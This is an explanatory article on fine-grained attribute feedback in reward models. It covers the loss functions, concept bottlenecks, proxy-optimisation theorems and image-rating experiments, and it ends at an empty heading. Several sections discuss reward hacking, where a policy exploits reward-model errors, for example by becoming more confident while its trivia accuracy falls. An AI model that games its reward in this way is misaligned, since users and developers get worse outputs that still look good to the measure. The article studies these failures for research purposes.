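# Fine-grained feedback attributes in reward modelling

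## What a feedback attribute is and how it enters a reward

Reward modelling is a way of training AI systems on human judgements when nobody can write down a formula for a good output. People judge a sample of outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and give each output a number. They then train the generating model, called the policy, to produce outputs that get higher numbers. People may give one judgement of the whole output (overall feedback) or judge its properties separately, such as the factuality of an answer or the photorealism of a picture. A property that someone can judge separately is an attribute, and feedback on several attributes is one kind of fine-grained feedback.

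Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model on them. Third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples new outputs from the language model, now called the policy, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy to favour outputs that score well. Most implementations also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from its starting point. Because the learning signal in the third step comes from the reward model, the policy can't learn anything from the human judgements that the reward model failed to capture.

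### One answer, judged two ways

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model asked which three gases are most common in the Earth's atmosphere. The model answers in four sentences. It first explains that the atmosphere is a layer of gases held in place by gravity, then names nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, although the third gas should be argon.

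A rater who gives overall feedback compares this answer with another and picks the better one. If the other answer wins, the record contains only the fact that this one lost, without the reason. A rater who gives attribute feedback marks three problems: the opening sentence is irrelevant, since nobody asked what an atmosphere is; the sentence about carbon dioxide is false; and the answer as a whole is incomplete, because argon is missing.

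Those marks are finer than a verdict in two ways, and the literature uses "fine-grained" for both. They separate several attributes, and they attach to smaller pieces of text. Density refers to the size of the piece each judgement covers, and smaller pieces mean higher density. Either refinement can occur without the other. A one-to-five rating for the factuality of a whole essay isolates an attribute at the lowest density. A process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect, has high density but only one attribute. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a framework based on 141 surveyed papers, has separate dimensions for whether feedback concerns a whole instance or a feature of it and for how long a stretch of behaviour it covers. If a training run changes both attributes and density, its results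 cannot show which change helped.

Attribute feedback comes in four common forms:

- Ratings per attribute, where a rater scores one output on each property in turn. This records how good the output is on each, at the price of one extra question per attribute.
- Marked error spans, as in the atmosphere example, where a rater highlights the faulty words and names the kind of fault.
- Feature comparisons, which ask which of two outputs is better on one attribute, for instance which is more coherent. A looser variety concerns the feature itself, as when the owner of a household robot tells it that blue pillows are nicer than green ones.
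- Rubric criteria, a list of weighted checks, often written for a single prompt ("names argon"), which another model marks as met or unmet.

### From judgements to a number

Training on overall choices usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden strength and that a rater's choice is a noisy reflection of the difference between two strengths. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_c$ the output that the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives to output $y$. Training looks for the scores that minimise

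$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded choices, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into the predicted probability that a rater would choose $y_c$. If the two outputs have equal scores, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen output leads by 2 points, it adds 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, it adds 2.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding 10 to every score would not change it, as Lambert points out, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

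The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. If the atmosphere answer lost because of what it said about carbon dioxide, the reward model has to learn that from many other choices, in which false sentences, padding and length may well be correlated.

For attribute ratings the usual loss is a squared error, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, set beside the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose there are $K$ attributes, and a rater has given the output the scores $a_1, \dots, a_K$. The model predicts $f_1(x,y), \dots, f_K(x,y)$, and training minimises

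$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f_k(x,y) - a_k\big)^2\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over rated outputs. If the rater gave 2 for relevance, 1 for factuality and 3 for completeness, and the model predicted 3, 1 and 1, the loss on that output is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. The level of each score matters this time, and one output is enough, with no rival to compare it to. The two losses do not divide neatly between overall and attribute feedback, though. A developer who has feature comparisons in place of ratings can apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each attribute separately, and Wu and colleagues trained their completeness model in just this way.

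What the regression delivers is a list of $K$ numbers. To rank outputs or train a policy, a developer still needs one number, and the usual way to get it is a two-stage reward model:

$$R(x,y) = g\big(f_1(x,y), \dots, f_K(x,y)\big)$$

$R$ is the final reward, $f$ predicts the attribute scores, and $g$, the aggregator, combines them. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used this structure to predict how satisfied people were with generated images. Its $f$ was a small neural network with one output per attribute, and its $g$ was linear. A linear aggregator is essentially a weighted sum, $g = w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_K f_K$, where the weight $w_k$ sets how much attribute $k$ counts.

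Even with the scores fixed, the weights can change which answer ranks higher. Two more answers to the atmosphere question show how. The short one names nitrogen and oxygen correctly but omits the third gas. The long one names all three correctly but adds several sentences about gravity. The scores below are invented, but the weights are ones Wu and colleagues used in training: 0.5 for factuality, 0.3 for completeness, and either 0.3 or 0.2 for relevance.

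| | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward with relevance at 0.3 | Reward with relevance at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Long answer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With a relevance weight of 0.3, the short answer gets the higher reward, and at 0.2 the long one does. They tie at 0.25, where the short answer's lead of 0.6 in relevance exactly offsets its deficit of 0.5 in completeness. Factuality has the largest weight of the three but doesn't affect the comparison, because both answers score the same on it. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect in a real training run, where lowering the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 made the policy's answers about 11% longer.

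### What the two-stage model leaves out

The general form of this design is called a concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which uses the letters $f$ and $g$ the other way round, and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. For the x-rays, the model first predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and then used those predictions to compute how severe the arthritis was. One advantage is that a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see how the final grade changes.

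The attribute scores are a "bottleneck" because the predicted reward depends on the input only through them. Two answers with the same scores receive the same reward, whatever $g$ is. Suppose that raters also dislike a condescending tone, but the only attributes are relevance, factuality and completeness. A polite answer and a condescending one with equal scores will then tie, and no amount of extra data on those three attributes will break the tie. A model trained on overall feedback takes in the whole text, so it can learn to use tone, provided that tone affected enough of the recorded choices. It can also learn to use length, flattery or anything else that happened to correlate with being preferred.

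The restriction's effect on accuracy depends on the attributes. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues trained the two stages of a bottleneck one after the other. It had slightly lower error than an ordinary network trained directly on the severity grade (0.418 against 0.441). Radiologists use those ten findings directly when they assign the grade, so the list was close to the basis of their judgement. On the birds, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, the bottleneck named the wrong species 24.3% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. The bottleneck's higher error on the birds could be because the attributes were insufficient or because the model predicted them badly.

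A predicted score is a continuous number and may carry information beyond the attribute it is named after, which the literature calls leakage. For example, the difference between factuality scores of 0.74 and 0.71 for two answers might partly reflect their length. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this to the training objective, which requires each score to contain information about its attribute but does not require it to exclude other information.

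The order of training makes a large difference to leakage. Developers can train $f$ and $g$ jointly, so that errors in the final prediction also change the attribute scores, or they can fit $f$ to the attribute labels first and then fit $g$. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested bottlenecks that were a single concept wide. The jointly trained model had learned useful information about the target beyond that concept, while the sequentially trained model did about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise that limits leakage, and Collins and colleagues trained their image reward models this way. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues trained a text reward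 model jointly, which leaves more room for leakage. They also let the aggregator's weights depend on the prompt, so that correctness can count for more in a mathematics question than in a request for a poem, but the response still affects the reward only through its attribute scores.

### What happens when a policy pursues the reward

A reward model that predicts judgements well on existing outputs may still be a poor guide to new ones, and best-of-$n$ sampling is the test of this that takes the least compute. The policy produces $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Collins and colleagues call this rejection sampling, but Lambert reserves that name for also fine-tuning the policy on the outputs that were kept. Best-of-$n$ alone leaves the policy unchanged, which makes it a convenient substitute for a full training run,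 and $n$ determines how strongly it optimises for the reward model's score. A standard measure of this optimisation is the KL divergence, roughly how far the selected outputs have moved from what the policy would ordinarily produce. Zhang and colleagues calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. It is 0 at $n = 1$ and only about 5 at $n = 405$, so each further increase takes many more samples.

Stronger optimization also exploits the reward model's mistakes. If the model overrates long answers on completeness, the highest-scoring of 405 candidates will tend to be a long one, whether or not it is more complete. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Researchers usually detect it by scoring the same outputs with a second, more trustworthy "gold" reward model and looking for the point where the two scores diverge. Reward hacking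 differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. As Lambert explains, a policy that hacks its reward does get better at what the reward model measures, but that measure doesn't fully match the goal.

Attribute feedback can fail in three ways, which suggest three questions to ask about the evidence. The first is whether the attributes were the right ones, or whether something that matters to people, such as tone, was left out. The second is whether the attributes were measured well. A rater who has never heard of argon may accept the sentence about carbon dioxide, and a model trained on such ratings will accept it too. The third is whether the attributes were combined well, since a shift of 0.1 in one weight can reverse a ranking.

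All three faults make the reward predict the target preference (the judgement it is meant to match) less well than it should. A researcher can partly tell them apart by fitting a flexible aggregator to the raters' own attribute scores. If this aggregator predicts the overall judgement poorly, the list of attributes is the likely cause. If accuracy drops only when $f$'s predictions replace the human scores, the predictor is at fault, and if it drops when a weighted sum replaces the flexible aggregator, the combination is at fault. The test is imperfect because careless ratings of the right attributes can give the same result as careful ratings of the wrong ones.

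## Theory of missing, correlated and noisy attributes

A reward that leaves out an attribute people care about can do more harm than good. For example, if people care about relevance and factuality but the reward covers only relevance, training on it should make answers more relevant but may still leave people worse off overall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when this happens.

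Their model describes a state of the world by $L$ numbers $s_1, \dots, s_L$, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility $U(s)$, which represents the target preference, rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which combinations are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The designer gives an optimiser a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. The optimiser then moves through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum.

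By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a state $s^*$, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. This happens simply because missing attributes use up room under the constraint that the included ones could use. Suppose that a missing attribute $k$ were still above its floor at $s^*$. Lowering it slightly would not change the proxy, which does not depend on $k$, but it would reduce $C$ and leave room under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy value, so $s^*$ would not be the maximum.

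### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

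Suppose every floor is 0 and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 90, which leaves a little room. The table shows one possible path, on which the optimiser raises the first two attributes equally, lowers the other two equally and wastes nothing.

| Stage | State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6.0 | 18.0 |
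| Spare room used up | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All attributes equal | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| True utility back at its starting value | (6.68, 6.68, 2.32, 2.32) | 13.4 | 18.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy more than doubles, while true utility ends 3.9 below where it began. Nearly all of that loss comes at the end, when true utility falls by 3.9 as the proxy gains its last 0.8. The proxy was a good guide up to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, so anyone who had checked only the early part of the run would have concluded that the missing attributes did not matter.

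### When a loss is certain

Theorem 1 does not by itself imply any harm, since people might hardly care about the attributes that fall. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. The main condition is compactness, which means that for any level of utility $u$, the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. A large enough change in any direction therefore leads to something either impossible or worse than $u$. Some missing attribute must also have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, for any $u$ and any choice of proxy attributes, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or below. Conversely, without compactness, there is some incomplete proxy, and some way of optimising it, for which true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

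Sven Neth examines these conditions with a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. People care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, true utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimising the proxy from (3, 3), where true utility is 6, leads to about (4.25, 0), where it is 4.25. If the minimum for beauty is lowered from 0 to −10, happiness can reach 4.32, so the optimiser gives up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 of happiness and true utility falls to about −5.7. True utility would keep falling without limit as the minimum was lowered further.

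But the outcome in the same example depends heavily on the floor. With the floor back at 0 and a start at (2, 2), worth 4, optimisation ends at 4.25 and people are better off, even though compactness holds. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest value, such as satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, and proxies surely can fail there too.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some missing attribute starts above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees a loss. The recommendation example meets the condition because, with well-being at 0, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, less than the starting 18. From a poor start such as (3, 3, 3, 3), worth 12, the same optimisation would end at 14.1, an improvement. So a model that already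 writes accurate answers has more to lose from a reward that omits accuracy than a model that seldom does.

### What a regression learns when an attribute is missing

Here the designer chose the proxy by hand. A reward model learns its weights from data, in which attributes usually occur together, and this changes the problem. Suppose that people value two attributes of an answer, detail $x_1$ and accuracy $x_2$, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target preference is $U = 0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2$. The two attributes have a correlation of 0.7 in the training data, perhaps because careful writers supply both. If accuracy is missing from the list, a regression of $U$ on detail alone gives it the weight

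$$\tilde w_1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(U, x_1)}{\text{Var}(x_1)} = 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.72$$

The extra 0.42 is omitted-variable bias, because the coefficient on detail includes the effect of the accuracy that tends to accompany it. The 0.72 is still correct as a prediction about existing answers, since an answer with one more unit of detail has on average 0.7 more accuracy and is 0.72 better overall. The one-attribute reward has a correlation of 0.86 with the target, which would satisfy most developers.

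A policy can break the pattern, though, by inventing particulars. Suppose this adds one unit of detail and lowers accuracy by one unit. The reward model predicts a gain of 0.72, but the answer actually gets worse by 0.3, because 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. An extra unit of detail makes the answer worse whenever it lowers accuracy by more than half a unit, and this reward does not account for that loss. The bias can also be negative. If the correlation in the data had been −0.7, the learned weight on detail would have been −0.12, and the reward would have discouraged detail although people like it.

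A learned weight thus reflects both the attribute and the dataset. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of regression to define a reward's reliance on several features. They stress that this reliance changes when the policy's own outputs replace the dataset.

### How noise moves weight between attributes

Now suppose that accuracy is on the list but raters judge it unreliably. Write each rating as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the true value of the attribute and $E$ a random error unrelated to anything else. With a single attribute of true weight $w$, the regression learns

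$$\tilde w = \frac{\text{Cov}(U, X)}{\text{Var}(X)} = w\,\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)} = \alpha w$$

The error makes the denominator larger and adds nothing to the numerator. The fraction $\alpha$ is the reliability of the ratings, so if half the variance in the ratings is noise, the estimated weight is half the true weight. Random error in the overall judgement $U$ makes the estimate less precise but does not shift it. The formula is exact for linear regression. For logistic regression, the statistical form of the Bradley-Terry loss, it is an approximation that works when effects are modest or errors are small, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

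Shrinkage alone would do little harm, since halving the only weight leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. The trouble starts when a second, correlated attribute is easier to measure. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the true attributes, and suppose that raters judge detail perfectly and accuracy with reliability $\alpha$. The regression on both then gives

$$\tilde w_2 = w_2\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1/\alpha - \rho^2}, \qquad \tilde w_1 = w_1 + \rho\,(w_2 - \tilde w_2)$$

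Detail gains a fraction $\rho$ of any weight that accuracy loses. With the earlier values ($w_1 = 0.3$, $w_2 = 0.6$, $\rho = 0.7$), the weights are as follows.

| Reliability of accuracy ratings | Weight on detail | Weight on accuracy | Predicted effect of one unit more detail and one less accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.15 | +0.46 |
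| 0 (same as omitting it) | 0.72 | 0.00 | +0.72 |

The true effect is −0.30 in every row. A noisy attribute behaves like a partly missing one, and it does not take much noise to get the sign of this trade wrong. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give 0.8 as a conventionally acceptable reliability for a psychological scale with several questions. A single question from a six-question scale of that quality would have a reliability of about 0.4, and an attribute rating is typically a single question. The weights are also wrong when both attributes are equally noisy. With a reliability of 0.4 for each, they are 0.21 and 0.26, nearly equal, although accuracy should count twice as much.

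Rating more examples with the same reliability doesn't help, because a larger sample makes the estimated weight more precise without removing its bias. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated data in which hot weather causes both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of the heat, with a reliability of 0.4, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations. For one setting with 30,000 observations and weak correlations, they calculate that a regression would find such a spurious contribution 76% of the time, when the nominal error rate is 5%.

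According to *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, noise in one attribute inflates another's weight when the two are positively correlated and push the outcome in the same direction, or are negatively correlated and push it in opposite directions. Otherwise the other weight shrinks. In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) produced both results with data on 7,395 patients with vascular disease. They added artificial noise to one measurement at a time and re-estimated how strongly systolic blood pressure predicted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Noise in the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, exaggerated the estimate, while noise in diastolic pressure weakened it. If good qualities in answers tend to occur together, inflation is the likely result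 in reward modelling.

If developers of a two-stage reward model fit the aggregator $g$ to individual human ratings, it gets the distorted weights in the table. If they first train $f$ to predict the ratings from the text, random errors largely average out over many examples, and an aggregator fitted to those predictions can have weights much closer to 0.3 and 0.6. This resembles regression calibration, one of the corrections that Brakenhoff and colleagues list. It reduces only errors unrelated to the text, so it does not remove consistent mistakes, such as accepting the false sentence about carbon dioxide, or the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating.

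### How far the assumptions hold for a trained policy

Developers do not optimise a policy without limit. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy has a known form, which Lamparth and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This training makes some of the original policy's outputs more likely and others less likely, so the relevant attribute correlations are the ones in those outputs.

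The detail-and-accuracy example shows how much this can reduce the problem. Suppose that the two attributes follow a joint normal distribution in the original policy's outputs, with correlation $\rho'$, and that the reward is 0.72 times detail. Then average detail rises by $0.72/\beta$ and average accuracy changes by $0.72\rho'/\beta$, so true utility changes by $0.72\,(0.3 + 0.6\rho')/\beta$. If $\rho'$ is 0.7, as in the training data, true utility rises by $0.52/\beta$, about three-quarters of what the correct two-attribute reward would achieve at the same $\beta$. The incomplete reward lowers true utility only if $\rho'$ is below −0.5, for example because the policy makes things up in its most detailed answers. The normal distribution is a convenient assumption that may well fail for the rare outputs a small $\beta$ pushes the policy towards.

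Tests on a fixed dataset can't show which case a developer is in. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for attempts to remove a bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward. They construct four starting policies for which the same corrected reward gives identical results on the evaluation data, even if that data includes the true reward. Training on the corrected reward succeeds cleanly from one starting policy but lowers the true reward from another.

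In a practical example, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a standard reward model, with and without a length penalty. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, an attribute nobody had targeted. Shorter answers may directly account for some of the lost accuracy, and the experiment tested only one small model with one reward model.

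The proof of Theorem 1 also needs attributes to compete. They clearly do in an answer of limited length, because a sentence of detail takes the place of a caveat. Relevance and factuality need not compete in the same way, and a policy with room to improve may raise both, as the recommendation system effectively did until it had no room left. Competition can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$ alone. Giving up a unit of $x$ allows another unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum together. Whether it does damage to leave a padding penalty out of a rubric, or an attribute reward model out of a training run, therefore depends on what the policy can gain by neglecting the missing attribute.

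Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy as a remedy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in true utility per unit of the constraint that the attribute uses up, which is $1/(2s_i)$ in the recommendation example. At the start, this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers had picked the right two attributes. All four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and beyond that point the attributes missing from the proxy become more valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who keeps switching to the most sensitive attributes can guarantee steady improvement until the highest sensitivities are equal, provided that the optimiser moves slowly and wastes nothing. If each proxy instead pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive and the optimiser holds all others fixed, the process converges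 to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, when the proxy was used because measurement was difficult. A less demanding strategy is to stop as soon as true utility begins to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. In the recommendation example, that would mean stopping at 20. Applying the strategy to a reward model would require collecting new overall judgements during training, and these can still miss harms that appear late or that raters cannot see.

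### When every attribute is on the list

The danger remains even with a complete list of attributes, because the aggregator may combine them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. By Theorem 6.1, if the possible attribute values are bounded, unlimited optimisation of some tradeoff proxy leads to a true utility of $\eta$ or less if and only if some point on this frontier has a true utility of $\eta$ or less. In one example, a restaurant is run by an AI agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. A proxy that rises with both can still have its maximum where satisfaction is completely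 sacrificed to the number of meals.

In the recommendation example, the worst points on the frontier, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), have a true utility of 10. A sufficiently bad aggregator of all four attributes can therefore do more damage than leaving two of them out, which gave 14.1. Modest errors do much less damage. If the proxy is a weighted sum that counts revenue double, optimisation ends at a true utility of 18.9, which is above the starting value and just below the maximum of 20. Counting revenue three times gives 17.3, and counting it eight times gives 13.4.

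The theorem proves only that bad tradeoff proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how often training would produce one. Their companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, explains why a probability is hard to calculate. If simpler proxies are treated as more likely, which is the natural approach, the answer depends on the formal language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make catastrophe as likely or as unlikely as one wants. Rating noise is one ordinary way to get a badly wrong exchange rate. In the table of reliabilities above, detail should count half as much as accuracy, but at a reliability of 0.4 it counts four times as much, an eightfold error.

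## Real preferences compared with a target built from known attributes

In the examples so far, the attributes, their weights and the amount of noise were known. Developers who train a reward model on human preferences know none of these. Collins and colleagues trained reward models on the same set of images for two targets: human ratings in Experiment 1, and a rule over three known attributes in Experiment 2. Attribute feedback made the reward model worse when the target was human ratings and better when it was the rule.

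### Experiment 1: predicting human ratings

Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) had collected the ratings for *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, a study of how an image's purpose changes people's opinion of it. They had four images for each of 1,338 prompts, a little over 5,000 in all. Nine raters scored each image from 1 to 4, three judging it as a phone background, three as an illustration for a presentation and three as a T-shirt graphic. Collins and colleagues averaged the nine scores and labelled each image good or bad by comparing its average with a threshold they set by hand. They trained on half the prompts and kept a quarter each for validation and testing.

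The attribute labels came from AI models. PaLI, a model that answers questions about pictures, judged whether each image was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. Collins and colleagues chose these eight attributes to cover positive and negative properties, and relevant and irrelevant ones, so the list was not their best guess at what the raters cared about.

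Four more attributes measured how well the image matched its prompt. A method called VQ² turns a prompt into questions, and a second model estimates the probability that the answer to each is yes. If the prompt describes a green dog to the left of a river, the questions include whether there is a dog and whether it is green. Collins and colleagues sorted the questions into objects, adjectives, actions and relations, averaged the probabilities within each group and applied a threshold to each average. They counted an image as aligned on a group if its prompt produced no questions in that group.

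All the reward models took the same frozen embeddings of the image and the prompt as input. An embedding is a list of numbers produced by an already trained network, and "frozen" means that training the reward model doesn't change that network. The model for overall feedback was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which predicted good or bad directly. Each attribute model used the same kind of network as its first stage and an aggregator fitted to the human labels as its second.

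Collins and colleagues measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model trained on overall feedback predicted the held-out ratings better than the attribute models did. Adding the prompt-alignment attributes to the image-quality ones helped, and the aggregator then put most of its weight on alignment, but the model trained on overall feedback was still more accurate. No model did very well, since all the plotted scores lie between 0.54 and 0.70.

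Attributes compare even worse when labelling costs are included. If every label costs the same, labelling 1,000 images on twelve attributes costs as much as collecting overall labels for 12,000 images. The two-stage model also needs overall labels to fit its aggregator.

### Which images people preferred

A reward model that predicts old ratings slightly better may not be any better at choosing new images. To test this, Collins and colleagues generated new images for the test prompts and scored them with the reward model trained on overall feedback and the one trained on all twelve attributes. This is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling. They kept 194 pairs of images on which the models strongly disagreed, with each model favouring a different image. Three people compared each pair and could answer "unsure". In eight separate tasks, people said which image was more distorted, more photorealistic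 and so on.

The last column of the table estimates the rater time needed for one usable answer. It is the average time divided by the share of answers that named one of the images.

| Question | Overall-feedback model's image | Attribute model's image | Unsure | Average time | Time per decided answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 25.6% | 24.9% | 49.5% | 52.7 s | 104 s |
| More distorted | 36.9% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 56.1 s | 82 s |
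| More photorealistic | 31.1% | 31.4% | 37.5% | 19.4 s | 31 s |
| Brighter | 30.2% | 26.1% | 43.6% | 18.4 s | 33 s |
| More captivating | 18.4% | 19.1% | 62.5% | 20.2 s | 54 s |
| More visually compelling | 20.6% | 15.8% | 63.6% | 16.2 s | 45 s |
| More chaotic | 13.7% | 12.4% | 73.9% | 24.1 s | 92 s |
| More disturbing | 8.2% | 8.6% | 83.2% | 19.2 s | 114 s |
| Funnier | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 12.8 s | 914 s |

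People had no clear preference between the two models' choices. The overall-feedback model led by about four votes out of 582 (three on each of 194 pairs). It won 51% of the decided votes, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or more if the three raters of a pair tended to agree. A large advantage for either model is unlikely, at least on these images, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The gaps on single attributes are at most about 5 points, which chance could also produce in a sample of this size.

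The high unsure rates matter when choosing which attributes to collect. Hardly anyone could say which image was funnier, so paying for that label on these images would have been a waste, even though it was the quickest to give. Judging photorealism took only a little longer and produced a usable answer about 45 times as often.

Assuming that each attribute takes as long to judge as overall preference overstated the time needed for attributes. Judging all eight took 186 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as one overall judgement, rather than eight times as long. Distortion alone took longer than the overall judgement, perhaps because people had to search the picture for faults. These times are for comparing two images, and they could differ for scoring one image at a time.

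### Experiment 2: a target with known attributes

Experiment 2 kept the images but replaced the human ratings with a decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no checks. The tree used PaLI's labels to check whether an image was photorealistic, then whether it was visually compelling, then whether it was chaotic, and it ended in a verdict of good or bad. Since the tree ignored the prompt, the reward models received only the image embedding. Collins and colleagues compared four of them:

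- The model trained only on the tree's verdicts served as the baseline for overall feedback.
- A two-stage model trained on the three attributes in the tree predicted the verdicts better than the baseline.
- A two-stage model trained on those three plus the other image-quality attributes gained little or nothing from the extras.
- A two-stage model trained only on attributes outside the tree did dramatically worse.

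The three correct attributes helped because they record information that the overall verdict leaves out. An image could be bad because it lacked photorealism or because it was chaotic, and the baseline model has to learn from many examples that these are different faults. The attribute labels identify them on every image. However, the comparison holds the number of images fixed, so the attribute model had three extra labels for each one. At the speeds in the table, people would have taken about 60 seconds to supply all three, slightly longer than one overall judgement takes. Adding them would roughly double the labelling time per image, and the comparison doesn't show whether twice as many overall labels would have done as well.

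Even the model with the right attributes did not score perfectly, although PaLI's labels completely determine the target. Collins and colleagues suspect that the embeddings don't contain enough information to recover the attributes. The linear aggregator could also limit the score. For example, a tree might label photorealistic images good if they are compelling, and all other images good if they are chaotic. No weighted sum of the three attributes can reproduce this, because photorealism makes some images good and others bad. The test described earlier, which uses PaLI's own labels in place of human scores, could distinguish the two causes.

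In the model with only the wrong attributes, the aggregator gave weight to attributes related to the missing ones, such as "captivating", which is close in meaning to "visually compelling". This is omitted-variable bias again. The substitute works for images that are both captivating and compelling, or neither, but not for the rest. The list had no near-synonym for "photorealistic". The baseline model didn't have this problem because it could learn photorealism directly from the embedding, without a named attribute.

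### Why the results differ

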